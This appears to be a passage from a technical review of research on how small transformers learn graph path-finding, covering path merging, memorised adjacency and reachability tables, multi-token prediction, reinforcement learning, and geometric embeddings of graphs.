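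2. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight at the last position, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowered the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, they marked that movement of information as important.
3. They did the same in all earlier layers, and marked a movement as important if changing it noticeably altered an important weight in the last layer or lowered the answer's score.
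4. For each important movement, they asked what caused it. They replaced one node label in the input with a label that appeared nowhere in the graph, or erased one token's position, and recomputed the match between query and key. If the match changed by more than √*d*/10, where *d* is the width of the model's vectors, the movement depended on that label or position.
5. Starting from the first layer, they kept a movement only if both positions already held the information on which it depended. The receiving position then counted as holding the information from both. Finally, they discarded every movement with no route to the output.

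The second step uses a large value because, in some layers, a position attended strongly to every token except one, and the exception carried the information. Setting weights to zero would have missed this pattern.

Suppose a head moves information from the 5 in edge 5→6 to the 5 in edge 3→5. Replacing the label 5 would break the match between them, so the method would record that the head used this label. If the movement happened in layer 1, the method could keep it, because each position holds its own label from the start. It would reject a layer 1 movement that depended on the label 3 being at the position of the 6, because nothing could have brought that label there yet.

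The procedure takes so much compute that the researchers could apply it only to small models. A six-layer model reading 128 tokens has 98,304 attention weights, and the number of forward passes grows with that number times the number of features to test.

They then sorted the remaining movements into those that joined two sets and those that copied from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges carried each node on the correct path from the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

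### How often the analysis found path merging

The test used 2,000 new inputs: 100 naïve graphs, and 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19. In the model trained on all balanced graphs, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the inputs in each group. To check whether the method would find merges in any network, the researchers ran the same analysis on an untrained model with random weights. There it found path merging in 5% of the naïve graphs, in 5% of the balanced graphs with a lookahead of 1, and in none of those with longer lookaheads.

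However, the analysis also finds these merges in models that give wrong answers. In the model trained on naïve graphs, path merging explained 88% of the inputs with a lookahead of 5, but the model's accuracy on them was only 26%. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, it explained 84% of the inputs with a lookahead of 19, where accuracy was 50%. An unbroken series of merges shows that information about the path reaches the last position, but evidently the model can still choose the wrong node.

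A second measurement, the share of merges that are maximal, separates good models from bad ones more clearly. Kim and He call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the successful model, 69–86% of merges were maximal, depending on the test group. In the model trained on naïve graphs, the share was 63% at a lookahead of 2 but at most 34% at lookaheads of 5 or more.

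Even the successful model therefore falls well short of perfect doubling. It has more layers than the longest lookahead requires, so training does not require every merge to be as large as possible. The researchers say this is why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 still worked at 13 and 14 but failed at longer ones. It had learned merges large enough for its training graphs but had not learned to double every time.

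The analysis shows that merges are present and that many of them affect the output, but not that they are sufficient to produce the model's answers. The study did not test this by disabling everything outside the reconstructed computation and checking whether the model still answered correctly. Kim and He acknowledge that the models may run other algorithms or simple rules alongside path merging on some inputs.

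### The analysed models had no causal mask

These models use the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with several changes. Most importantly, the researchers removed the causal mask, because the edges come in random order and a node may need information from an edge that appears after it.

The mask matters a great deal for this algorithm. Take the edge list in its original order:

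`1 2 | 1 3 | 2 4 | 3 5 | 5 6`

Both appearances of node 3 come before the only 6. With a mask, neither could receive information from the 6, so node 3's set could never contain the goal. A search backward from the goal would still work here, because the 6 can attend to everything before it. In a shuffled list, the mask would block some merges in either direction, and the model would have to complete them at later positions.

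Frydenlund found some evidence that this is a real obstacle. Small decoder-only models failed on star graphs when the edges were fully shuffled, but learned some small stars when the edges of each arm appeared in order from the centre outwards.

The embeddings are also unusual. Each node label and each position has its own coordinate, and the model concatenates the label and position embeddings instead of adding them. This makes it easy to replace one label without changing anything else, which the reconstruction depends on. It may also make label matching easier to learn than with ordinary embeddings.

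Kim and He also trained decoder-only models with learned embeddings and rotary position encoding, which is now common in large language models. But they used these models only to check how learning changes with size and did not reconstruct their computations, so their evidence for path merging at every node comes from small models without a mask. In decoder-only models, the closest findings are the tree model's merging of path segments at the last position and the attention patterns in Sheshadri and colleagues' hackathon project, in which positions attend to edges further along the graph. Both suggest that some form of merging can occur with a mask, but neither shows a full set of reachable nodes at every node.

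### Larger graphs and larger models

Learning became unreliable as the graphs grew. The researchers trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs with a maximum size between 9 and 49 nodes, using 14 sets of random starting weights for each size. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution after 236 million examples. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the maximum size rose. Frydenlund reads their chart as showing a success rate below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes. Among the successful runs, the lowest loss on naïve graphs also rose at an increasing rate.

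This is compatible with the near-perfect model for 41 nodes, which trained on almost four times as many examples. Frydenlund also notes that the accuracies in that first experiment come from the best model, not an average over many runs. A small transformer can learn to search graphs of this size, but most attempts fail.

More parameters did not help. With the maximum graph size fixed at 31 nodes, Kim and He trained models of 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, with four runs each. In all of them the loss plateaued before the model found a real solution. The larger models reached the plateau sooner but did not reliably leave it sooner. Decoder-only models, with two runs per setting, gave similar results. So did models that received each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", though for these the researchers varied only graph size.

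The experiment on model size is narrower than the phrase "increasing scale" suggests. The researchers made the models wider but did not systematically test adding layers, even though the number of layers determines how far path merging can reach. Even the largest model is tiny compared with a commercial language model.

Frydenlund independently found the same difficulty with decoder-only models, star graphs and a different training algorithm. Fewer runs succeeded on larger graphs, and the outcome varied widely with the starting weights. Since the two studies differ in so many details, the problem is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of either set-up.

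### Letting the model write down its search

Kim and He tried two ways of letting a model write out its search.

One was depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end, then returns to the last node with an unexplored child. In the example, the search might visit nodes 1, 2 and 4. Node 4 is a dead end and node 2 has no other child, so the next node is 3. The model receives the graph and the nodes visited so far, and must output the next one. This requires identifying dead ends and finding unexplored edges, but never looking far ahead.

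A three-layer model learned this task at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes, so the number of layers need not grow with the graph. But training became harder as the graphs grew. With the graph size fixed at 35 nodes, the researchers compared models with 0.4 to 47.2 million parameters. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each example took so much more computation that the advantage disappeared.

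A seven-layer model was less accurate the further back the search had to go. In the example, the search goes back two nodes, since it abandons nodes 4 and 2. The model was right 84% of the time when the search had to go back one node, 56% for two and 15% for fifteen. When the researchers inserted blank tokens at random places in the list of visited nodes, accuracy rose to 100% for one and two nodes, and 87% for fifteen. However, the blanks did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

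The other approach, selection-inference, divides each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child, and then names such a child. For example, after the edges 1→2 and 2→4, it should select node 1 and then name its unvisited child, node 3. Models with four layers again struggled as graphs grew, and extra parameters did not help. They did well at selecting a node but poorly at naming its child in large graphs.

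That last result is surprising because naming the child requires no lookahead. The model only has to find an edge that leaves a known node and check that its target is not on the list of visited nodes. On large graphs, then, some of the difficulty lies in retrieving the right edge from a long list, not in planning a route. Frydenlund reached a similar view by having models write out the first and last node of every arm of a star before answering. The models could list the first nodes in the correct order but failed to match them with the right last nodes, even though this only requires following edges, not choosing between branches. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

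### The forecast and later results

Kim and He concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training. They added that much larger models might still learn to solve it, and that training on progressively harder examples or using an architecture that reuses its layers might help. They made this forecast when reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering, were only beginning to appear.

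Rameshkumar and colleagues, including Saparov, tested it on large language models in 2025 by asking for complete paths in graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Two ordinary models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, failed at smaller lookaheads than two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Overall, accuracy dropped at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when the start node had many branches. OpenAI's larger o3 model, which they tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

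These results go against a strong reading of the forecast, since a lookahead of 100 is five times the maximum in the small-model experiments. But they don't refute it directly, because the forecast was about standard training, not reinforcement learning, and the models wrote out their search. The collapse at greater lookaheads is consistent with the prediction that written search would not remove the difficulty. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these limits do not apply to current ones.

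The errors also suggest that the models have trouble retrieving edges. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which DeepSeek R1 had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them the model overlooked an edge it needed, and in 5 it missed one of the two edges leaving the start. After such a mistake it usually searched the wrong branch correctly. When the researchers gave the models a graph without branches and listed its edges in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect, even on very long chains.

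Frydenlund accepts that learning gets harder with graph size but argues that poor results on graphs with random labels are weak evidence of how well a language model can search for a proof or a plan written in ordinary language. Random labels carry no meaning that could help a model find the next edge, so search in these graphs may be hard for reasons that do not apply elsewhere.

The suggestion about training from easy to hard has some theoretical support. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. It proves that this training is enough for the model to learn depth-first search and apply it to deeper trees. In this set-up the tree is hidden and the model discovers it by moving through it, so the model never has to find an edge in a long list.

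## Looking up edges and reachability stored in the weights

A model that has memorised a graph can choose the next node on a path with a single layer, without searching a long list of edges. *ALPINE* (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2024) explains how. Its training sequences have the form `s t s a b c t` (source, target, path) and all come from one fixed graph, whose edges are never listed in the input. Given a new pair, `s t`, the model has to write a valid path in one attempt.

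### A path from two tables

Wang and colleagues start with an algorithm that a programmer could write by hand, using the graph's adjacency and reachability matrices:

1. Begin at the source.
2. Find every node that the current node has an edge to and that can reach the target.
3. Pick one of these nodes at random, add it to the path and move there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the current node is the target.

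Filling in the reachability matrix in effect does the search in advance. The matrix already rules out every dead end, so the algorithm never looks ahead or backtracks.

In the example graph, with start 1 and goal 6, node 1 has edges to 2 and 3. Apart from the start and goal, the nodes that can reach 6 are 3 and 5. Only node 3 is in both sets, so it comes next. The same rule gives 5, then 6.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out step 2 by adding two numbers for each candidate node *k*:

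P(next node = *k*) = softmax over *k* of ( *W*ᴹ(current, *k*) + *W*ⱽ(target, *k*) )

The feed-forward layer's matrix *W*ᴹ acts as the adjacency matrix, and the attention head's value matrix *W*ⱽ acts as the reachability matrix. The head attends to the target node, which is always the second token, and retrieves that node's row of *W*ⱽ. The current node is the last token, so the feed-forward layer at that position can look up its row of *W*ᴹ.

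Suppose each entry is 1 where the relation holds and 0 where it doesn't. At node 1, with target 6, the scores are:

| Candidate | Edge from 1? | Can reach 6? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Node 3 has the highest score, but softmax gives it a probability of only 38%. If the entries are 10 instead of 1, the probability is over 99.9%, so with large weights the sum acts as a logical "and".

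Wang and colleagues proved that such a transformer exists for any graph, with an arbitrarily small error rate and an embedding only two numbers longer than the list of nodes. To look up the current node's edges, the feed-forward layer must first pick out that node from a vector that mixes it with the target's row of reachability entries, which marks every node that can reach the target. Since the current node is also marked in that row, its entry in the mixed vector is larger by 1 than any other. The layer subtracts a constant from every entry and sets negative results to zero, which leaves only the current node.

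### What training writes into the tables

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To study this, Wang and colleagues simplified the model further by fixing the attention on the target, replacing the feed-forward layer with a single matrix and removing the normalisation steps.

Let N(*i*, *j*, *k*) be the number of times the training data contains current node *i*, target *j* and next node *k*, and let N(*i*, *j*) be the total over all *k*. The training loss is

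ℓ = − Σ N(*i*, *j*, *k*) · log P(*k* | *i*, *j*)

and its derivatives are

∂ℓ / ∂*W*ᴹ(*i*, *k*) = Σ over *j* of ( N(*i*, *j*) · P(*k* | *i*, *j*) − N(*i*, *j*, *k*) )

∂ℓ / ∂*W*ⱽ(*j*, *k*) = Σ over *i* of ( N(*i*, *j*) · P(*k* | *i*, *j*) − N(*i*, *j*, *k*) )

In both formulas, the first term is how often the model predicts node *k* and the second is how often *k* actually came next. Gradient descent lowers a weight when its derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative.

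For *W*ᴹ, the second term is always 0 if the edge *i*→*k* never occurs in the data. As long as node *i* occurs with some other continuation, the derivative then stays positive and the weight keeps falling. If the edge does occur, the weight can't fall forever, because the first term shrinks towards 0 as the weight drops and the derivative then turns negative. If the data never continue a path from node *i*, the weights in its row don't change. After training, edges that occurred in the data should therefore have higher weights than other pairs.

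The same argument applies to *W*ⱽ. Training pushes up the weight for target *j* and node *k* only when *k* comes next on a path whose target is *j*, so the model misses many true facts about reachability. From the sequence `1 6 1 3 5 6`, it learns that nodes 3, 5 and 6 lead to 6. It doesn't learn that node 1 leads to 6, because node 1 is the source and never comes next. It also doesn't learn that node 3 can reach node 5, although the path goes from 3 to 5, because the target of this sequence is 6. And it learns no connections that require joining this path to another one.

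A small experiment with this simplified model agreed with the derivation. Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of paths from a ten-node graph. One set contained only single edges, another added 20% of the longer paths, and the third contained every possible path. In all three cases, *W*ᴹ recovered the edges of the graph, while *W*ⱽ matched the reachability recorded in the training set. The two smaller sets included the edges from node 5 to 6, 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9, but the weights trained on them did not encode that 5 can reach 8 or 9.

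### Two known stretches that do not make a path

Suppose the training data for the example graph consist of its five single edges and the path 1→3→5. The data then include every edge on the route from 1 to 6, but the only sequence with target 6 is `5 6 5 6`, so node 6 itself is the only node recorded as leading to 6.

At node 1, with target 6, nodes 2, 3 and 6 now each score 1. Nodes 2 and 3 have an edge from node 1, and node 6 has a reachability entry for the target, but no node has both. The model might step into the dead end at 2, jump to 6 along an edge that does not exist, or happen to choose 3. The weights store 1→3→5 and 5→6, but no entry connects them.

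Wang and colleagues sort test pairs by how far the source is from the nearest node on record for the target, and call this the pair's degree. (It has nothing to do with the number of edges at a node.) Most of their own results by degree are in charts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the test on many random graphs of 100 nodes. Their accuracies for ordinary next-token training are in the last column:

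| Degree | Node on record for the target | Training path that would put the pair (1, 6) here | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the source | one that passes through 1 on its way to 6 | 92.6% |
| 1 | a neighbour of the source | one that starts elsewhere and passes through 3 on its way to 6 | 86.6% |
| 2 | a node two edges from the source | 3→5→6 | 63.8% |
| 3 or more | only nodes further away | 5→6 | 30.8% |

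The drop comes after degree 1, as the one-layer rule predicts. A pair of degree 1 needs one edge added before a recorded stretch, which the sum of the two tables provides. From degree 2 on, no neighbour of the source has a high entry for the target.

These models still find most of the degree-2 paths, more than the example suggests. Much of this success is probably due to guessing. In Zhong and colleagues' graphs, a node has about five outgoing edges on average, and several of them may lead to the target. A lucky guess can take the model to a node with a neighbour recorded in the weights as reaching the target, and the rule works again from there.

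The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy. The same models got 89.3% of all test paths right because most test pairs in these graphs have degree 0 or 1.

### Inside the full models

The derivation assumes a simplified transformer that already attends to the right position, so Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers. They generated random graphs without cycles, with 100 to 500 nodes and a 5% chance of each possible edge. Half of the connected pairs went into the training set, with 20 random paths for each, and the rest were for testing. The training set also included every edge. Each embedding had 120 numbers, and the models ranged from one layer with one head to six layers with six heads.

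Accuracy stayed above 95% with 100 or 200 nodes, was 91–95% with 300, and was mostly 80–90% with 400 or 500. Adding attention heads made little difference. Adding layers helped slightly on the larger graphs, but three layers did about as well as six.

When the graph is stored in the weights, the main limit is storage. A table with one row per node does not fit without loss into vectors much shorter than the number of nodes, so accuracy falls as the number of nodes grows beyond the embedding size. Depth matters far more when the model reads the graph from the prompt, because each layer extends the search.

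Wang and colleagues then looked inside the one-layer models to see whether the models had learned the same rule. When predicting the next node, the models put almost all their attention on the target token, most clearly in the graphs with 100 and 200 nodes. This supports the assumption of fixed attention.

Recovering the two tables took more work, because a real feed-forward layer is not a single matrix and processes the current node and the target together. The researchers passed each node through the relevant parts of the model separately and recorded its effect on the output scores. This is valid only if the layer's response to both nodes together is close to the sum of its responses to each. The cosine similarity between the combined response and that sum was between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

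In the recovered edge table for 100 nodes, the large entries corresponded almost exactly to the real edges. The match was looser in bigger graphs, but most real edges still stood out. The gap between the average weights of edges and non-edges grew during training and then levelled off.

For reachability, the researchers compared the average weights of three groups of pairs: those recorded as connected in the training data, those connected but not recorded, and those not connected. The recorded pairs had clearly higher weights than the others. The connected but unrecorded pairs had almost the same weights as the unconnected ones, which is the most direct evidence for the account. The researchers could make this comparison only for graphs with 100 and 200 nodes, because the models stored reachability too imprecisely in larger graphs.

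These readings of the weights are correlational. Experiments that swapped internal vectors give causal support to the edge-chaining account of trees, whereas the evidence here is a derivation, a match between weights and tables, and a drop in accuracy at the predicted point. Together these make a good case for the lookup account in one-layer models. In deeper models, the case rests mostly on accuracy, which was also much lower at degree 2 and above with six layers and six heads.

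### Blocksworld

Wang and colleagues also tested the account on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which an agent rearranges coloured blocks by moving one at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements. Each arrangement is a node, each legal move is an edge, and a plan is a path from the current arrangement to the desired one. The researchers trained on 80% of all pairs of arrangements and tested on the rest.

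One-layer models reached almost 100% accuracy, even with 30-dimensional embeddings. Attention was again on the target, and the recovered edge table almost perfectly matched the legal moves.

In the recovered reachability table, the columns for 24 of the arrangements had visibly lower weights, which the theory explains. In these arrangements, all four blocks form a single stack. Each has only one neighbour, the one with the top block on the table, so a path that enters it can only leave the way it came. The training paths never visit a node twice, so these arrangements occur only at the start or end of a path. The training data therefore contains no record of them leading anywhere else, although every arrangement can reach every other.

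But the near-perfect score doesn't measure the ability to join stretches of path. No test pair in this experiment had degree 2 or more, so each needed at most one edge in front of a recorded stretch.

### A mistaken description of these models

*From Sequence to Structure*, by Dai and colleagues, says that both *ALPINE* and the study by Saparov and colleagues describe models that merge candidate paths from a provided edge list. But *ALPINE* does not give its models an edge list, and they merge paths poorly.

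The mistake matters because the description combines two opposing results. The models of Saparov and colleagues can join two stretches from the prompt within a single forward pass. In *ALPINE*, the stretches come from different training sequences, and ordinary training doesn't combine them into a new entry in the weights. Later researchers tried to fix this weakness in joining memorised stretches beyond a single edge.

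### Predicting two steps ahead

Zhong and colleagues, who include two of the *ALPINE* researchers, changed the training objective to multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict the next token and one or more tokens after it. Meta and DeepSeek have used versions of it in their language models. In this study, the model makes the extra predictions only during training, and it still writes a path one node at a time.

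In their simplified model, a new matrix *W*ᵀ, the transfer layer, converts the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

score of *k′* two steps ahead = Σ over *k* of ( *W*ᴹ(current, *k*) + *W*ⱽ(target, *k*) ) · *W*ᵀ(*k*, *k′*)

The gradient makes *W*ᵀ resemble the adjacency matrix. If node *k* is a likely next step and *k′* often follows it, the weight *W*ᵀ(*k*, *k′*) rises. Once *W*ᵀ contains the edges, errors in the second prediction also change the reachability table.

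For example, suppose the example graph also has nodes 7 and 8, with edges 7→8 and 8→5. The training data include the paths 7→8→5→6 and 1→3→5, but no path to 6 that passes through node 3. Training on these paths encodes in *W*ᵀ that node 5 can follow either 8 or 3. At node 7, with target 6, the model should predict that 5 comes two steps later. If it gives 5 too low a probability, training raises the scores of the nodes that lead to 5, which increases both *W*ⱽ(6, 8) and *W*ⱽ(6, 3). *W*ⱽ(6, 3) now records that node 3 leads to 6, and the model can use that entry when it starts from node 1.

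As a side effect, the same error also raises *W*ᴹ(7, 3), although the graph has no edge from 7 to 3. In a simplified 100-node model where the researchers set *W*ᵀ to the true edges, these false edges stayed weak, with an average weight of 0.16 compared with 1.90 for real edges. The newly learned reachability was much stronger, at 0.34, compared with 0.63 for recorded pairs and about zero for other pairs.

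In full models the improvement is modest. In one comparison on graphs of 100 nodes, predicting a second token raised accuracy at degree 2 from 63.0% to 66.0%. Zhong and colleagues got larger gains by making two changes to the method. They gave the transfer layer the true next node during training, so that errors in the first prediction did not affect the second, and they replaced the matrix with a small transformer. The best versions reached about 73% at degree 2 and 45% at degree 3 or more, up from 64% and 31%. Adding layers to the main model improved accuracy only marginally.

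The method also needs a large enough embedding. On graphs of 300 nodes with embeddings of 120 numbers, predicting a second token reduced accuracy at degree 2 from 56% to 50%. With embeddings of 320 numbers, accuracy rose slightly, from 56% to 57%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the signals from the two predictions conflict when the embedding is too small for the graph.

On Blocksworld, ordinary training reached 46% with 100 paths of each length and 78% with 500. Training to predict two tokens, with both additions and a six-layer transfer layer, reached 53% and 86% on the same sets.

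### Learning from attempts

All six *ALPINE* researchers, with two others, went on to study reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own paths and receives rewards for them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, first sharpened the earlier result about ordinary training. Assume that the model's output depends only on the current node and the target. Then the lowest possible loss is at

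P(*k* | current, target) = N(current, target, *k*) / N(current, target)

so the best the model can do on its training data is to reproduce how often each next node followed each pair. If a pair never occurs, any output is equally good as far as the loss is concerned. Frequency matters too. On Blocksworld, some edges that were in the training data but rare got low weights.

The main experiments used one-layer models and a random graph of 100 nodes, with about a fifth of the connected pairs used for training. One training method was policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models. If the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else, its loss is identical to that of ordinary training on the valid paths the model has just written, so its advantage comes from the new data. Suppose the model in the earlier example practises on the pair (1, 6) and by luck writes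 1, 3, 5, 6. Training on that path records that nodes 3 and 5 lead to 6. The model has found the connection by trial and error, without inferring it from the two stretches it knew.

In the experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs, while further ordinary training on the same data steadily reduced it. But policy gradient also gradually reduced the variety of paths the model wrote, until it gave only one for each pair, even where several were valid. As this happened, the model's accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved this variety but limited how well the model could learn its training pairs.

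The other method, Q-learning, is common in game-playing programs and rare in language models. It deals with transitivity more directly. The model learns a value for each step, which should equal the immediate reward plus the best value available from the next node. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for arriving at the target and subtracted 1 for any step along an edge that does not exist. With target 6, the values on the example graph settle as follows:

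| Step | Immediate reward | Best value from the next node | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5→6 | 1 | 0 (the path ends) | 1 |
| 3→5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→6 (no edge) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 (the path ends) | 0 |

The value of reaching 6 passes back along the edges, from 5 to 3 to 1, so no training path has to run the whole way from 1 to 6. The tie that misled the model under ordinary training is gone, and node 3 has the highest value.

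For the simplified transformer, the researchers proved that the weights settle, up to a constant that cancels out, at

*W*ᴹ(*j*, *k*) = A(*j*, *k*) − 1

*W*ⱽ(*i*, *k*) = R(*i*, *k*)

where A and R are the true adjacency and reachability matrices, including the entries that *ALPINE*'s models missed. The proof requires the model to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, however unpromising. A graph of 100 nodes has a million of these. The rewards also have to come from something that knows which edges exist, and ordinary training gets no such help.

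Q-learning with these step-by-step rewards matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did clearly better on new ones. It also kept producing several valid paths, because every valid next step ends up with the same value. When the researchers rewarded only complete valid paths instead of individual steps, accuracy fell to almost zero. Q-learning was slower to learn when training included pairs that the original model had never seen.

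### Graphs on which ordinary training does better

The follow-ups to *ALPINE* use random graphs or Blocksworld and come from overlapping groups. Results on other kinds of graph suggest that "cannot learn transitivity" overstates the limit. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) also tested whether transformers can infer connections from training examples instead of from a graph in the prompt. The models could learn connectivity in grid-shaped graphs, more easily when the grid had few dimensions, but struggled with graphs that had many separate pieces. Increasing the size of the graph helped more than increasing the size of the model, whereas in *ALPINE* accuracy on random graphs fell as the number of nodes grew.

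The sharpest contrast comes from Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who trained models on three quarters of the 10,000 paths in one fixed star-shaped graph of 50,000 nodes. The models found up to 100% of the paths they had not seen. They seem to place nodes that are close in the graph close together in their embeddings.

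## Moving by a learned distance to the goal

A model that has learned how far each node is from the goal can find a path without looking ahead, by repeatedly moving to the neighbour nearest the goal. In the example graph, with start 1 and goal 6, node 3 is two edges from the goal and node 2 has no path to it, so the model moves to node 3. The hard part is learning vectors that are similar for nodes that are close in the graph. The model can then estimate the distance between two nodes by comparing their vectors.

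### Distances in a memorised graph

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, found signs of this in a transformer that had memorised a directed graph of 200 nodes with no cycles. The training data contained every edge and all the paths between some of the connected pairs of nodes. Each sequence gave the goal before the path.

To see how the model chooses the next node, the researchers reduced it to a single attention head with no feed-forward layer. The head attended mainly to the goal and the current node, so they wrote a simplified algorithm that ignores every other token:

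1. Take the value vectors of the goal and the current node, which are what the head copies from those two positions.
2. Add them together.
3. Compute the inner product of this sum with every node's embedding, and move to the node with the highest result.

The score of a candidate node *k* is therefore

score(*k*) = *v*_current · *e*ₖ + *v*_goal · *e*ₖ

This has the same form as *ALPINE*'s sum of two tables, except that the goal's term fell gradually as the average length of the paths from *k* to the goal increased. The model therefore tends to choose the current node's neighbour that is nearest the goal. This would explain why the model's paths were shorter on average than the graph's paths between the same nodes.

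Khona and colleagues expected a rule of this kind from Bayes' theorem, which splits the choice of the next node into three terms:

log P(next | current, goal) = log P(goal | next, current) + log P(next, current) − log P(goal, current)

The last term is the same for every candidate. The middle term rules out nodes that the current node has no edge to, so the first term determines how the neighbours rank. If the probability of ending at a goal falls exponentially with distance, its logarithm falls linearly, and the best neighbour is the one nearest the goal. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proof.

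On 500 pairs of nodes held out of training, the simplified algorithm found a valid path for 99.8% and the full model for 99.6%. This is weak evidence that the two work the same way, because any two methods that are almost always right will have similar accuracy. A second test compared the paths themselves on 2,000 held-out pairs, using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. More than 75% of the paths were identical. This is better evidence, because a graph of this kind often has several valid paths between two nodes, but the two methods may still have chosen different paths for up to a quarter of the pairs. The simplified algorithm also leaves out the current node's own embedding, which the full model adds to its output.

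The result does not settle whether the model learned distances or a table like *ALPINE*'s. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that the training and test paths overlap, so the model could succeed by joining path segments it had already seen. Nodes near a goal may also have appeared on more of the training paths to it, which alone could raise their scores. The model's small size favours distances, because it found paths for all the held-out pairs with embeddings of only about 20 numbers, too few for an exact table of 200 nodes. The researchers did not test whether altering the embeddings changed the paths.

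### A lookup table or a map

The star-graph experiment by Noroozizadeh and colleagues removes the overlap, because the arms of a star share only the centre. Each question names only the end node of an arm. In the hardest version, the researchers trained the model to output only the first node after the centre, so it got no help from later steps. The model still predicted that node on held-out arms with up to 100% accuracy.

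They distinguish two ways in which a network could store the edges. In associative memory, the embeddings Φ are arbitrary, and a matrix *W* between them records which nodes share an edge:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the information:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

Associative memory works like a lookup table. To find the first node of an arm, the model would have to look up the node before the end node, then the node before that, up to about ten times. Its 12 layers might have room for these lookups, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that such a chain would be extremely hard to learn when training gives feedback only on the final answer. With geometric memory, which is more like a map, the model can compare the end node with each neighbour of the centre and choose the closest match, provided all the nodes of an arm have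 similar embeddings.

The trained embeddings fit the second description. The end node of an arm was closer to the first node of the same arm than to the first nodes of other arms, including on arms the model had never seen as paths. The order of learning also counts against a chain of lookups. A model that traced the path back from the end node should learn the steps from last to first, but this model learned them in no particular order.

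The map forms even without training on paths. A model trained only on separate edges developed the same clusters. After further training on paths, this model reached high accuracy on unseen arms, but its accuracy soon collapsed as training continued.

### How separate edges can produce a map

Each edge says only that two nodes are neighbours, so it isn't obvious how training on edges could place distant nodes correctly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to the graph Laplacian, a matrix that also appears in the next study. It is

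*L* = *D* − *A*

where *A* is the adjacency matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix with the number of edges at each node. For an undirected graph, if *x* assigns a number to every node, then

*x*ᵀ*Lx* = sum over edges (*i*, *j*) of (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

This sum is small when neighbours have similar numbers. The eigenvector of *L* with the smallest eigenvalue assigns every node the same number, so it contains no information about the graph. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, varies as smoothly as possible across the graph without being constant.

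If we ignore the direction of its edges, the example graph is a chain, and its Fiedler vector (up to scale) is:

| Node | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.97 |

The values order the nodes along the whole chain, even though the matrix records only which nodes are neighbours. From node 1, node 3 is the right next step because its value is closer than node 2's to the goal's value of −0.97.

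Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network with only an embedding layer and an output layer on the edges of several small graphs. Its embeddings converged to the Fiedler vector and the next few eigenvectors. Transformers produced similar but less tidy arrangements, and the researchers conjecture that transformers store a mixture of a map and a lookup table.

It is still unclear why training favours a map when a lookup table would work. The same small networks could store the edges as a lookup table when the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, so lack of capacity isn't the reason. A map isn't easier to find either, since on a tiny star it took about a hundred training steps to form, while a lookup table took two. For stars and rings, a map also isn't much more compact. Training doesn't always produce a map, and on a ring, larger initial embeddings combined with a low learning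 rate produced a pure lookup table.

### Whether the model needs the map

Similar embeddings within each arm show that the map exists, but not that the model uses it. The nearest thing to a causal test is another experiment in which Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the full-sized transformer's embeddings at random values and trained it on the star task. It still failed after 50,000 rounds. They treat this as preliminary evidence that associative memory cannot easily support the task.

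Freezing the embeddings changes what a model can learn, so it does not show what the successful model relies on. The frozen model may also fail simply because it hasn't stored the edges. In *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), a small attempt to repeat the work on stars with ten arms, the ordinary model found about 60% of the paths. The model with frozen embeddings found none, but it also recalled only 0.5% of the edges, and a model that hasn't stored the edges can't find paths by any method. This is one person's status report and not a full replication, but it shows that a frozen model's memory of edges needs checking before its failure on paths can count against lookup.

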